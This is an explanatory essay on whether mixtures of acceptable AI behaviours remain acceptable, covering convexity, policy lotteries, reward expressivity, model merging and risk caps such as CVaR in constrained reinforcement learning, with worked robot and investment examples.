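# Do acceptable AI behaviors stay acceptable when they are mixed or averaged?

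## What it means for acceptable behavior to be convex

A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. A solid disc is convex because a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, but a crescent is not, because the line between its tips passes outside it. For AI systems, the question is whether everything between two acceptable ways of behaving is also acceptable. Developers rely on some answer to this whenever they average the numbers inside two models or train one model on the merged opinions of many people.

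### A robot and a pillar

A robot drives down a corridor and reaches a pillar after ten steps. At each step, it moves sideways by a steering number between −1 (hard left) and +1 (hard right). To clear the pillar, it must be at least 6 units off the center line when it arrives. Steering −1 at every step puts it 10 units to the left, and steering +1 at every step puts it 10 units to the right, so both clear the pillar.

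The robot's operator can combine them half and half in several ways. If the operator tosses a coin once, at the start, and the robot keeps to the chosen side, it never hits the pillar. If the operator instead averages the two steering numbers, the result is 0, and the robot hits the pillar every time. Tossing a coin at every step is nearly as bad, because the lefts and rights mostly cancel. The robot then gets past only if at least eight of the ten tosses agree, which happens in 112 of the 1,024 possible sequences, or about 11%.

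Whether a mix of two acceptable behaviors is acceptable therefore depends on the mixing operation and the space it acts on. For averaged steering, the space is the line from −1 to +1, and the acceptable values form two separate pieces, from −1 to −0.6 and from 0.6 to 1. For the single coin toss, the space is the probability of going left, and every value from 0 to 1 is acceptable. Averaging the steering values with weights of 10% left and 90% right gives 0.8, which clears the pillar, but the set of acceptable steering values is still not convex, because convexity requires every weighted average of acceptable values to be acceptable.

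Robots do fail this way, usually because of behavior cloning, which trains a neural network to copy demonstrations by minimizing the squared difference between its output and the demonstrated action. Suppose half the demonstrations steer −1 and half steer +1. An output a has an average squared error of ½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)², which simplifies to a² + 1 and is smallest at a = 0, so the training favors steering straight into the pillar. Bishop (1994) warned in *Mixture density networks* that the average of several correct target values need not be correct. *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) reports a physical example that closely matches the pillar case. A policy cloned from 100 demonstrations of pushing a block around an obstacle, half to each side, learned to push the block forward into the obstacle.

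In *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of navigation system on the same roughly 10,000 demonstration routes and tested them in simulation. Two methods that output one action per observation collided in 56% and 71% of trials with familiar numbers of obstacles, and in 80% and 85% of trials on new maps. Two others, which model a range of possible actions and so can in principle pick a side, collided about as often (55% to 81%). They also changed heading abruptly several times as often as the system Peng and colleagues designed, as one would expect from a robot that keeps switching sides.

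That system first selects a passage between obstacles, using its previous selection as one input, and then computes an action for that passage. It reached the goal in 96.5% of familiar cases and 95.2% of new ones. According to the paper, averaging and switching fit these results, but neither has been proved to be the cause of each collision. Averaging remains a plausible cause because a network that received the same list of passages but did not select one succeeded in only 25.8% of familiar cases and 10.7% of new ones.

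### The vocabulary

A policy is a rule that gives the system's action, or the probability of each possible action, in each situation. "Steer −1 until past the pillar" is a policy. A language model is also a policy, because it gives probabilities for the next piece of text after any text so far. A reward function scores behavior, and training tries to make the system maximize that score. For example, a reward function might give one point for reaching the end of the corridor and minus a hundred for touching the pillar.

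A weighted average of x and y is (1 − t)x + ty, where t is a number from 0 to 1. At t = 0 this is x, at t = 1 it is y, and at t = 0.25 it is a quarter of the way from x to y. Both x and y can also be lists of numbers, which are averaged position by position. These lists may be very long, such as the hundreds of billions of parameters in a large language model.

A lottery between policies means choosing one policy at random and following it for the whole run. It is also an average, though of probabilities and not of actions. If one policy goes left with probability 1 and the other with probability 0, a fair lottery between them goes left with probability 0.5. (For longer tasks, theorists often track expected visit counts, meaning how often on average a policy takes each action in each state.)

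The acceptable set is the collection of behaviors, models or reward functions that pass a stated standard. The standard has to be stated because whether a mixture stays acceptable can depend on it. For example, the robot that tosses a fresh coin at every step fails the standard "never touches the pillar" but passes "touches the pillar in at most 95% of runs".

A set is convex if (1 − t)x + ty belongs to it for every x and y in the set and every t from 0 to 1. Mixtures of more than two members then also belong to the set, because we can build them two at a time. For example, a mixture of 20% A, 30% B and 50% C is the same as 20% A and 80% of a second mixture, which is 37.5% B and 62.5% C. If A, B and C belong to a convex set, the second mixture does too, and so does the full mixture.

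Designers can combine behaviors in at least seven ways, and each works on a different kind of object:

- Lotteries between policies: pick one policy at random and follow it for the whole run.
- Averaged outputs: at every step, average the actions or the action probabilities of several policies.
- Averaged rewards: train one system on a weighted sum of several reward functions.
- Pooled human judgments: turn the ratings or preferences of several people into one verdict or one score.
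- Compromise rules: blend two principles into a single rule for what to do.
- Merged network weights: build one neural network by averaging the numerical parameters of several.
- Different policies in different systems: average nothing, and let systems that are each acceptable alone operate side by side.

### A test for convexity

Many standards require the score of x, written f(x), to be at least c. The score might be a distance from the pillar or the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. An exact condition on f determines whether the set of x that pass is convex.

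Border (2019), in *Quasiconvex Functions I*, a set of lecture notes, calls a function quasi-concave if its value at any average of two points is never below the lower of its values at those points:

f((1 − t)x + ty) ≥ min{f(x), f(y)}

A function f is quasi-concave exactly when, for every c, the set of points where f is at least c is convex. Border leaves the short proof as an exercise.

Suppose first that f is quasi-concave and that x and y both pass, so f(x) and f(y) are at least c. Any mixture of x and y scores at least as high as the lower of these two scores, so it also passes.

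For the other direction, suppose the passing set is convex at every threshold. Take any x and y, and let the threshold c be the lower of f(x) and f(y). Both points pass, so by convexity every mixture of them passes too. Every mixture therefore scores at least the lower of f(x) and f(y), which is the definition of quasi-concavity.

In the pillar example, the score of a constant steering number s is the final distance from the center line, which is 10 times the absolute value of s. Both −1 and +1 score 10, but their average scores 0, so the function fails the test. Its graph is a valley. Along a straight line, a quasi-concave function can rise, fall, or rise and then fall, but it can't fall and then rise.

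Every concave function is quasi-concave. A function is concave when the score of an average is at least the average of the scores, and an average of two scores is never below the lower one. Some quasi-concave functions are not concave, such as the cube of x, which rises along the entire number line. The test is therefore fairly mild. A mixture can be much worse than the better of its two ingredients, as long as it is no worse than the other one.

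The test covers every threshold c, so a score can fail it and still have a convex passing set at some thresholds. For example, if the corridor's owner requires a distance of at least 0 units, every steering number passes, and the passing set is convex even though the score is a valley. Failing the test means that there is some threshold at which both ingredients pass and a mixture of them does not. We have to check separately whether the threshold in force is one of these. For a standard of the form "harm must be at most c", the same reasoning applies to minus the harm.

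### Several standards at once

Real systems usually face more than one standard. If each standard has a convex passing set, then the intersection of those sets, which contains the behaviors that meet every standard, is also convex. To see why, suppose x and y meet every standard. Each passing set is convex, so it contains every mixture of x and y, and any such mixture therefore meets every standard too.

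A rule of the form "follow one of these conventions" works differently. The acceptable set is then a union, meaning everything that belongs to at least one of several sets, and a union of convex sets is usually not convex. Passing the pillar on the left, with steering from −1 to −0.6, is a convex set. So is passing it on the right, from 0.6 to 1. The union of the two has a hole in the middle with a pillar in it. (There are exceptions. If one convention is simply a stricter version of the other, the union is just the looser set.)

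Adding a requirement can therefore sometimes restore convexity. If the robot must clear the pillar *and* keep to the right, the acceptable steering numbers shrink to a single range, and any average of them is safe. The navigation system of Peng and colleagues does something close to this. Once it has a passage, its training pulls the output toward a weighted average of the demonstrated action and a reference action that points through that passage. Averaging is dangerous between passages but useful within one. When Peng and colleagues removed the reference action from training, collisions in familiar cases rose from 3.2% to 25.8%.

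### Why developers need an answer

Averaging is routine in AI development. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how it is done in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from scores on its own attempts. Developers with several rewards usually add them together, and they commonly give each reward its own weight. The paper also reports that the weights do not always produce the intended behavior. If one objective is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it whatever its weight. A 50–50 average of two sensible reward functions therefore may not produce behavior halfway between what each would produce alone.

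AI training also combines human opinions. According to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), the standard method collects people's comparisons of model answers, fits one reward model to the pooled judgments, and trains the AI on its score. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) describes majority vote as the standard way to settle disagreement among annotators, the people who label training data, and argues that it silences minority views on subjective matters such as whether a text is toxic.

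Developers merge models too. The technical report *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026) describes a merged model as a weighted average of several models' parameters, "intended to inherit useful behaviors from each constituent model". This is more likely to work for some models than for others, depending partly on linear mode connectivity, meaning that performance stays high along the straight line between two networks' weights.

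Checking only the ingredients takes much less work than checking every mixture. With three models and weights in steps of 10%, there are 66 combinations to test, and with ten models there are 92,378. But inferring that a mixture is safe because its ingredients are safe assumes that safety is quasi-concave. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) comes close to stating this assumption explicitly. It considers merges of a base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions, with an instruct model, which has, and argues that any such merge is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone". If the base model is the less safe of the two, this claim is the inequality above in words.

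In the paper's tests of two pairs of models across a range of mixing weights, scores for avoiding toxic text fell toward the base model's level as the base model's share grew, while scores for hazardous knowledge stayed roughly flat. That is decent evidence for those models and those measures. "Inherently" is a much stronger claim, and nothing about averaging parameters guarantees it.

The inequality compares the mixture with both ingredients *on the same score*, but developers may well test each ingredient only on the job they built it for. Even if the inequality held, those tests would not show that the mixture can do both jobs. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, merged a model trained to refuse harmful requests with one trained to classify levels of harm. The merged models still refused 81–85% of attacks, but their classification accuracy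 was at most 12.9%.

Some teams do test the averaged model. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) averaged saved versions of its model from late in training, using several weighting schemes, and evaluated the results. It found signs of small gains in German but kept the unmerged version as its main base model.

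## Choosing at random between whole policies

When the operator tossed a coin once and the robot kept to the chosen side, the robot cleared the pillar in every run. More generally, if two policies each meet a limit on an expected score, any lottery between them meets it too. The proof is short if we describe a policy's behavior over a whole run as a list of numbers.

### Expected visit counts

Theorists usually model such problems as Markov decision processes. Each has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, and a table giving the probability of each next state after each action in each state. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. In the corridor, a state could be the robot's distance along the corridor and its offset to the side.

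The reward function gives a number to each action in each state, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 at the first step, 0.9 at the second and 0.81 at the third.

Let Pₙ(s, a) be the probability that the system is in state s and takes action a at step n, counting from 0. The expected visit count of that state and action is

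ρ(s, a) = P₀(s, a) + γP₁(s, a) + γ²P₂(s, a) + …

With γ = 0.9, a policy's visit counts add up to 10, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The policy's expected score is the sum of its visit counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. Two policies with the same visit counts therefore have the same expected score under every reward function of this kind.

Now take a lottery that follows policy A with probability 1 − t and policy B with probability t. At every step, its probability of being in state s and taking action a is (1 − t) times A's probability plus t times B's. The same is then true of the visit counts, and so of the expected scores:

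score of the lottery = (1 − t) × score of A + t × score of B

If policies A and B both have an expected score of at least c, so does any lottery between them, because its expected score is a weighted average of theirs. Likewise, if both policies keep expected harm within an upper limit, so does the lottery. The same holds for a list of such limits, because intersections of convex sets are convex.

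*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) builds a training method on this fact for developers who have examples of safe behavior but no list of the rules that make it safe. In its driving example, some drivers turn left and others turn right, for reasons the developer does not know, but all follow the same safety rules. If those rules are limits on expected costs, every mixture of the demonstrations obeys them too. The method therefore computes the convex hull of the demonstrations, the set of all their weighted averages. A new system can then pursue a new goal, such as driving straight, as long as it stays inside the hull.

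When behavior is described by visit counts, averaging demonstrations that pass the pillar on the left and on the right does not make hitting it acceptable. A robot that hits the pillar visits a state that neither demonstrator visits, and the average of two zeros is zero, so the collision lies outside the hull. The method can also use a shorter list of features, but then its guarantee requires every cost to be a weighted sum of those features. If the only feature were the robot's final offset, −10 and +10 would average to 0 and the collision would be inside the hull. The guarantee would not apply, though, because whether the robot hits the pillar is not a weighted sum of its offset.

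Lindner and colleagues also proved that the hull is the largest set of policies that can be certified as safe from the demonstrations alone. Any policy outside it would break some possible set of rules that all the demonstrators obey. In grid worlds and a driving simulation, the method learned safe behavior, while methods that inferred a reward function from the demonstrations often learned unsafe policies.

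If only expected scores matter, lotteries can also replace every other kind of policy. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves a version of this for a class of tasks that eventually end. For these tasks, a lottery over at most d + 1 deterministic policies (ones that always take the same action in the same state) can match any policy's expected scores on d criteria.

### A robot that should chime in one room

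So far we have started from limits and asked whether lotteries respect them. We can also start from a collection of acceptable policies and ask whether any limits describe it. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied whether a single reward function can describe such a collection. In one kind of task they considered, a "set of acceptable policies", the designer sorts all deterministic policies into acceptable and unacceptable. A reward function expresses the set if every acceptable policy earns the highest possible expected score and every other policy earns less.

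For some sets, no reward function does this. The paper's main example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take action 2 in exactly one state. For example, a robot might walk back and forth between a kitchen and a hall, starting in the kitchen. On each visit, it either stays quiet (action 1) or chimes (action 2). Its owner wants it to chime in exactly one room, no matter which, so that people nearby can hear it change rooms.

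With γ = 0.9, the visit counts for the kitchen add up to 1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + …, or about 5.26. The hall gets 0.9 times as much, or about 4.74. If the robot earns one point per chime, the four deterministic policies score as follows:

| Policy | Expected score | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet in both rooms | 0 | No |
| Chime only in the hall | 4.74 | Yes |
| Chime only in the kitchen | 5.26 | Yes |
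| Chime in both rooms | 10 | No |

Rewarding chimes does not work, because the acceptable policies score in the middle and the unacceptable ones score at the ends. No other reward function works either. Together, the two acceptable policies chime once and stay quiet once in each room, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The two pairs therefore have the same total score under any reward function. If both acceptable policies score the maximum M, the unacceptable ones total 2M, and since neither can score more than M, each scores exactly M, the same as the acceptable ones.

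This calculation assumes that the robot keeps alternating between rooms, which fits the two-step runs that Abel and colleagues list. But they proved that the impossibility holds for any discount factor and any way that states follow one another. The best actions in one state do not depend on which of the best actions the system takes in other states. So if chiming and staying quiet are each part of some best policy in both rooms, every combination of them is also a best policy.

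The paper also covers a weaker requirement, under which acceptable policies may have different scores as long as each scores higher than every unacceptable one. This helps with some tasks. If the owner objects only to chimes in both rooms, for example, one point per quiet step gives the three acceptable policies 10, 5.26 and 4.74 and the unacceptable one 0. The weaker requirement still fails for "exactly one room", because the two acceptable scores must add up to the same total as the two unacceptable scores, which is impossible if both acceptable scores are higher.

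Such failures also occur outside this example. In a grid, no reward function ranks the four policies "always go left", "always go right", "always go up" and "always go down" above all others. Abel and colleagues also drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting in small environments, and used a linear program to check whether a suitable reward function existed. In nearly every setting, some sets had none. The share of sets that a reward function could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, although Abel and colleagues warn that such trends may be specific to the environments they tested.

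### What several thresholds can do

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, allowed several reward functions, each with its own threshold. A good policy must meet every threshold, and a bad one must miss at least one. For the two-state example, Miura chose two thresholds that amount to requiring a chime score of at least 2 and at most 8. The policies that score 4.74 and 5.26 pass, while those that score 0 and 10 fail. (These limits also fit a robot that keeps alternating. If it stayed in the hall after the first step, the two good policies would score 9 and 1, and both would fail.)

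Two results in the paper say exactly when thresholds can do this, given finite lists of good and bad policies. We treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts:

- Some list of thresholds separates the good from the bad exactly when no bad policy lies in the convex hull of the good ones.
- A single threshold is enough exactly when the convex hull of the good policies and the convex hull of the bad ones do not meet.

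The first result follows from the convexity of threshold standards. If the good policies pass, so does every policy in their hull, including any bad one. Conversely, if a bad policy lies outside the hull, a flat boundary (a plane, in three dimensions) separates it from the hull. That boundary corresponds to one reward function with one threshold, so excluding each bad policy takes at most one threshold. If a single threshold separates all the good policies from all the bad ones, their hulls also lie on opposite sides of its boundary.

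In the chime example, the two hulls meet. A fair lottery over the good policies has visit counts of 2.63 each for chiming and staying quiet in the kitchen, and 2.37 each for chiming and staying quiet in the hall. A fair lottery over the bad policies has the same four counts, so one threshold can't separate the two pairs.

Several thresholds are always enough for deterministic policies, with one exception discussed below. This is because the visit counts of a deterministic policy are an extreme point, or corner, of the set of all possible visit counts, meaning that they are not a mixture of any other points in the set.

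To see why, suppose that a deterministic policy's visit counts were a mixture of two other policies' counts, each with positive weight. Visit counts are never negative, so wherever the mixture is zero, both policies' counts are zero too. Both policies must therefore take the deterministic policy's action in the starting state, since any other action would have a positive count. They then reach the same next states with the same probabilities, and the same argument applies there. So both policies have the same visit counts as the deterministic policy, and all three are the same point.

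A bad deterministic policy is therefore never inside the hull of good policies with different visit counts. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the corners are also exactly the visit counts of the deterministic policies for long-run averages without discounting, under a condition on how the states connect.

The exception is policies with identical visit counts. If a robot never leaves the kitchen, "chime in the hall" and "stay quiet in the hall" are different policies, but every reward function gives them the same value. Miura therefore requires that no good policy have the same visit counts as a bad one. The number of thresholds can also become impractical. Ten states with two actions each allow 1,024 deterministic policies, so the guarantee may require hundreds of thresholds, although a single threshold can often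 exclude many bad policies.

The guarantee does not cover bad policies that randomize. Suppose the robot tosses a fresh coin on every visit to decide whether to chime. Its visit counts are again 2.63, 2.63, 2.37 and 2.37, which puts it in the middle of the good policies' hull. If the owner objects to this robot, no list of thresholds will exclude it while keeping both good policies.

The lottery over the two bad policies also passes, because its average score of 5 is between 2 and 8. But half of its runs have chimes in both rooms and half have none, so the owner doesn't want any of them. More careful limits would not help, because the lottery over the good policies has the same visit counts and has to pass.

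### One coin per run or one coin per step

Three quite different robots therefore have identical visit counts. The last column below gives the share of runs in which the robot chimes on exactly one of its first two visits:

| How the robot decides | Expected score | Score of a single run | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin per run, to choose between the good policies | 5 | 4.74 or 5.26 | 100% |
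| One coin per run, to choose between the bad policies | 5 | 0 or 10 | 0% |
| A fresh coin at every step | 5 | Mostly between 3 and 7 | 50% |

Randomizing at every step instead of once per run can look harmless because it can leave visit counts unchanged. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) restates an older result that for any policy, there is a memoryless one with the same visit counts, meaning one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. The probability of an action in a state is the original policy's visit count for that action in that state, divided by its total visit count for the state.

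These probabilities need not equal the lottery's weights. Suppose policy A has a visit count of 9 in some state and always goes left there, while policy B has a visit count of 1 and always goes right. A 50/50 lottery between A and B has a count of 4.5 for left and 0.5 for right. To match these counts, the memoryless policy must go left 90% of the time in that state.

In the corridor, the recipe gives a robot that never hits the pillar, provided the state includes the robot's sideways position. The memoryless policy then tosses a coin only at the first step. After that, the robot is left or right of the center line, and only one of the two original policies ever visits that position, so the robot continues to that side. The earlier robot, which tossed a fresh coin at every step and usually crashed, had different visit counts.

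The chiming robot has no such help, because it can't infer from being in the kitchen what it did in the hall. A lottery keeps that information, since the first toss determines which policy the robot follows for the whole run. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) proved in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that two memoryless policies with the same visit counts also produce the same probabilities of whole runs. They note that this no longer holds once policies can depend on the past, and that a reward machine, which is a reward function with a small memory, can then give different rewards to policies with the same visit counts.

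For the chiming robot, the machine only has to store the last action. It gives one point whenever the robot does the opposite of what it did one step before. With the same discount, the lottery over the good policies scores 9 points, the lottery over the bad ones scores 0, and the robot with the fresh coin scores 4.5 on average. Only the first passes a threshold of 8.

A lottery between whole policies also preserves any standard that requires a minimum share of runs to go well. If 99% of A's runs and 99.5% of B's satisfy some rule, then 99.25% of a fair lottery's runs do, however complicated the rule is, because each run comes entirely from A or entirely from B. Flipping a coin at every step to choose between A and B can produce runs that neither policy would produce alone, and tests of A and B provide little evidence about those runs.

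Some standards fail even when the robot flips only one coin per run to choose its policy. Each good policy always chimes in the same room, but if a coin decides between two policies that use different rooms, a standard such as "the household knows which room has the chime" can fail. Two robots that must chime in different rooms would also have to share a coin flip, since separate flips could put them in the same room. Limits on the worst few percent of runs can fail too, because they are not simple averages over all runs.

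### Preferences between lotteries

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates a 2023 theorem by Bowling and colleagues that a reward function can represent a designer's preferences between policies exactly when those preferences satisfy five conditions. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for choice under uncertainty, and the fifth concerns time.

The classic axiom that matters most here is independence, which *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) explains with a biased coin. If two lotteries use the same coin and give the same result on heads, independence requires us to rank them by what they give on tails.

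Independence implies that a lottery between acceptable policies is also acceptable, even when acceptability isn't defined by a numerical threshold. Suppose a policy is acceptable if it is at least as good as some reference policy Q, and that A and B are both acceptable. By independence, replacing A with Q in a lottery between A and B doesn't make the lottery better, and neither does then replacing B with Q. After both replacements the lottery is just Q, so the original lottery was at least as good as Q.

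By the same argument, if A and B are both worse than Q, any lottery between them is also worse than Q. The two bad chime policies show that lists of limits lack this second property. Miura therefore suggests that acceptable sets of this kind can be seen as violating independence. But this depends on treating lotteries with the same visit counts as equally good. An owner who instead compares the share of runs with chimes in exactly one room satisfies independence. By that measure, a lottery over the bad policies correctly scores 0%.

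Such an owner violates the fifth condition instead. In Shakerinava and colleagues' version, this condition compares two lotteries that differ only in which of two futures is delayed by one step. With γ = 0.9, the delayed future has a 53% chance and the immediate one 47%, which exactly offsets the discount, so swapping the two futures should make no difference. Suppose both futures alternate between chimes and silence, one starting with a chime and the other with silence, and the extra first step is silent. In the first lottery, the future that starts with a chime is delayed, so every run alternates. In the second, the other future is delayed, so 53% of runs begin with two silent steps. An owner who wants alternation prefers the first lottery, so no reward function without memory can express the owner's preference.

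*Beyond Scalar Rewards* is mainly about a different kind of preference, in which one outcome is so bad that no benefit justifies any extra chance of it. A single number can't express this, because a large enough gain would always outweigh a small enough risk. Two numbers can, if policies are compared first by their probability of safety and by reward only to break ties. These preferences still satisfy independence, so lotteries preserve both acceptability and unacceptability. Shakerinava and colleagues proved that, with discounting, there is always a best policy that doesn't randomize.

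Maximizing a reward subject to limits is different, because the best policy may have to randomize. Suppose the owner now wants as many chimes as possible, with an expected score of at most 8. Chiming in both rooms scores 10, which is too much, and chiming only in the kitchen scores 5.26. The robot's best option is a lottery between the two, with a 58% chance of chiming in both rooms, which scores 8 on average. This meets the limit on average but exceeds it in 58% of runs.

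Abel and Ho list several kinds of goals as more expressive than ordinary reward, including constrained goals, ranked goals and satisficing, which means accepting any result that is good enough. They mark as unknown whether satisficing works with the efficient planning methods that ordinary reward allows. Training with more expressive goals may also be harder. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying objectives and argued that none is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimize with current techniques.

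## Limits on risk and demands of fairness

A lottery between whole policies meets any limit on an expected score that each policy meets, but many safety rules concern rare bad runs rather than the average run. Some of these rules cap the probability of harm, and others cap the average harm in the worst few percent of cases. Some kinds of mixing preserve the first type of cap but can violate the second, and other kinds do the reverse.

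### A cap on the probability of loss

Suppose an AI system invests $100 for an owner who accepts at most a 5% chance of losing any of it. The system can choose between two independent ventures. Each has a 4% chance of losing everything invested in it and otherwise breaks even, so either one alone meets the owner's limit.

The system can mix the ventures by tossing a coin and putting all the money into one of them, or by putting half into each. Acciaio and Svindland (2013), in *Are law-invariant risk functions concave on distributions?*, explain why these operations differ. Splitting the money averages the payoffs, so whatever happens, the owner loses the average of what the two ventures would have lost. The coin toss averages the probabilities and adds a new source of chance.

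If each option meets a cap on the probability of harm, a coin toss between them also meets it, because the lottery's chance of harm is a weighted average of the options' chances. The same holds for any limit on the share of runs that go badly. Splitting the money between the two ventures, however, can break the cap. The owner then avoids a loss only if both ventures do, which has a probability of 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16%. The chance of some loss is therefore 7.84%, which is above the cap.

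| | One venture | Coin toss | Half in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of some loss | 4% | 4% | 7.84% |
| Chance of losing all $100 | 4% | 4% | 0.16% |
| Expected loss | $4 | $4 | $4 |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of cases | $80 | $80 | $51.60 |

Most investors would probably prefer the split, which has the same expected loss and almost no chance of losing everything. The split fails the cap because the cap limits how often the owner loses, regardless of how much. Changing the cap to "at most a 5% chance of losing more than $50" would allow this split, but a split between two ventures that could each lose $200 on a $200 stake would break the new rule in the same way.

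In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) set out four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called measures with all four "coherent". Their "acceptance set" is an acceptable set whose members are uncertain payoffs, namely the financial positions that a regulator would allow a firm to hold. They required this set to be convex under averaging of payoffs, so spreading money over acceptable positions never creates an unacceptable one. A cap on the probability of loss fails this requirement.

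### The average of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, meets it. CVaR is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by probability, or whatever fraction the designer chooses. With a single venture, the worst 5% consists of a 4% chance of losing $100 and a 1% chance of losing nothing, so the average loss is $80. With the split, it consists of a 0.16% chance of losing $100 and a 4.84% chance of losing $50, so the average loss is $51.60.

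The general proof relies on the fact that no other 5% of cases has a higher average loss than the worst 5%. The split's average loss over its own worst 5% of cases is half of the first venture's average loss over those cases plus half of the second's. Neither venture's average over those cases can exceed its own CVaR. So the CVaR of the split is at most the average of the two CVaRs, and if both ventures are within a cap, the split is too. The same argument works for any weights.

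Lotteries are a different matter. Suppose the rule concerns the worst half of cases and the cap is 1. Policy A always loses 1, so its CVaR is 1. Policy B loses 2 with probability 0.25 and otherwise loses nothing. Half of B's worst half loses 2 and the rest loses 0, so its CVaR is also 1. A fair lottery between them loses 2 with probability 0.125, 1 with probability 0.5, and 0 with probability 0.375. Its worst half consists of all the cases that lose 2 and most of those that lose 1:

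(0.125 × 2 + 0.375 × 1) / 0.5 = 1.25

The lottery exceeds the cap, although its expected loss of 0.75 is lower than A's. Policy B met the cap on its own because its worst half included harmless runs. In the lottery's worst half, those harmless runs are replaced by runs of A, which each lose 1.

Tselishchev (2019) proved in *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall* that a lottery's CVaR, also called expected shortfall, is never below the weighted average of its ingredients' CVaRs. For example, in a fair lottery between A and B, the worst half of A's runs and the worst half of B's together make up half of the lottery's runs, and their average loss is the average of the two CVaRs. The lottery's own worst half must be at least as bad.

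If losses are never negative, a fair lottery between two policies that each meet a cap of 1 never scores above 1.5. In the extreme case, one policy fills nearly all of the lottery's worst cases with losses that average the cap, and the other adds a few enormous losses. These can raise the average by at most half the cap, because the second policy runs only half the time. A developer who plans to toss a fair coin could keep the lottery within the real cap by holding each policy to two-thirds of it.

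### What recent training methods limit

Four of five methods from 2025 and 2026 for training systems under risk limits use conditional value at risk (CVaR). *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines risk as both the likelihood and the magnitude of harm, and a cap on the probability of harm does not limit its magnitude. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) limits the average total cost in a robot's worst runs. The robot incurs a cost when it comes within a danger distance of an obstacle, so it gets a warning before it collides.

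This choice is a little awkward. Averaged payoffs matter in finance because an investor can split money between ventures. A robot usually can't take half of each of two routes, and averaging its steering may send it into the pillar. The natural way to mix two navigation policies is to choose between them by lottery, and the lottery may exceed a CVaR cap that both policies meet.

The damage is limited, though, because a CVaR cap also implies a probability cap. Suppose the average cost in the worst 5% of runs is at most 10. Then at most 5% of runs can cost more than 10, because otherwise every run in the worst 5% would cost more than 10, and so would their average. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) derives a bound on the probability of violation from a CVaR limit. Lotteries preserve this kind of bound even when they break the CVaR cap. In the example with policies A and B, only 12.5%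 of the lottery's runs lose more than 1, well below the 50% that the cap implies.

The two limits coincide when harm is all or nothing. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) applies the CVaR limit to a robot's speed in some tasks, but in navigation tasks it limits a quantity that is either 0 or 1. If that quantity is 1 with a probability of 2%, its average over the worst 5% of outcomes is 0.4. A CVaR cap of 0.4 is then a probability cap of 2%, so a lottery over behaviors that each meet the cap also meets it.

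*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) instead caps the probability that total cost exceeds a limit. One of its arguments is that estimates of CVaR from sample runs become unstable when the permitted probability is very low. The method's name refers to Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the chance of exceeding a limit using only the average cost and the variance. The bound is the variance divided by the sum of the variance and the squared gap between the average and the limit.

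A lottery between policies that each satisfy such a bound may violate it, even when the lottery's actual chance of exceeding the limit is acceptable. Suppose the limit is 10, one policy always has a cost of 0, and another always has a cost of 9. Neither ever exceeds the limit, and the bound is 0 for both. A fair lottery between them never exceeds the limit either, but its average cost is 4.5 and its variance is 20.25, so the inequality guarantees only that the chance of exceeding the limit is at most about 40%. A developer who relied on the inequality alone might reject a safe lottery.

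### Approval before and after the toss

Acciaio and Svindland argue that it is not natural to require a safety rule to accept every lottery between acceptable policies, because the coin toss adds risk. Weber (2003), in *Distribution-Invariant Risk Measures, Information, and Dynamic Consistency*, gives a reason to want this requirement anyway. If a position is certain to be acceptable once more information arrives, a consistent rule should accept it today. The CVaR cap violates this principle because it rejects the lottery between A and B before the toss, even though it would accept either policy afterward.

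Weber also applied the principle to rejection: a position that is certain to be unacceptable later should be unacceptable now. Under technical conditions, the accepted and rejected sets are both convex under lotteries exactly when the rule has the form

expected value of ℓ(loss) ≤ z

where ℓ is a function that never falls as the loss grows. A probability cap has this form, with ℓ equal to 1 for any loss and 0 otherwise. A CVaR cap does not. Its rejected set is convex under lotteries, by Tselishchev's result, but its accepted set is not.

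A rule of this form can also still hold when money is split, if ℓ curves upward. Suppose ℓ squares the loss. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so splitting money between two options can't raise the expected squared loss above the larger of their two values. In the investment example, it falls from 400 for one venture to 208 for the split. Policies A and B both have an expected squared loss of 1, and so does any lottery between them. Developers can therefore use this kind of rule if they need a limit that penalizes large losses and holds under both kinds of mixing. However, they must decide how steeply the penalty should rise, and "expected squared loss" is harder to explain to a regulator than "average loss in the worst 5% of cases".

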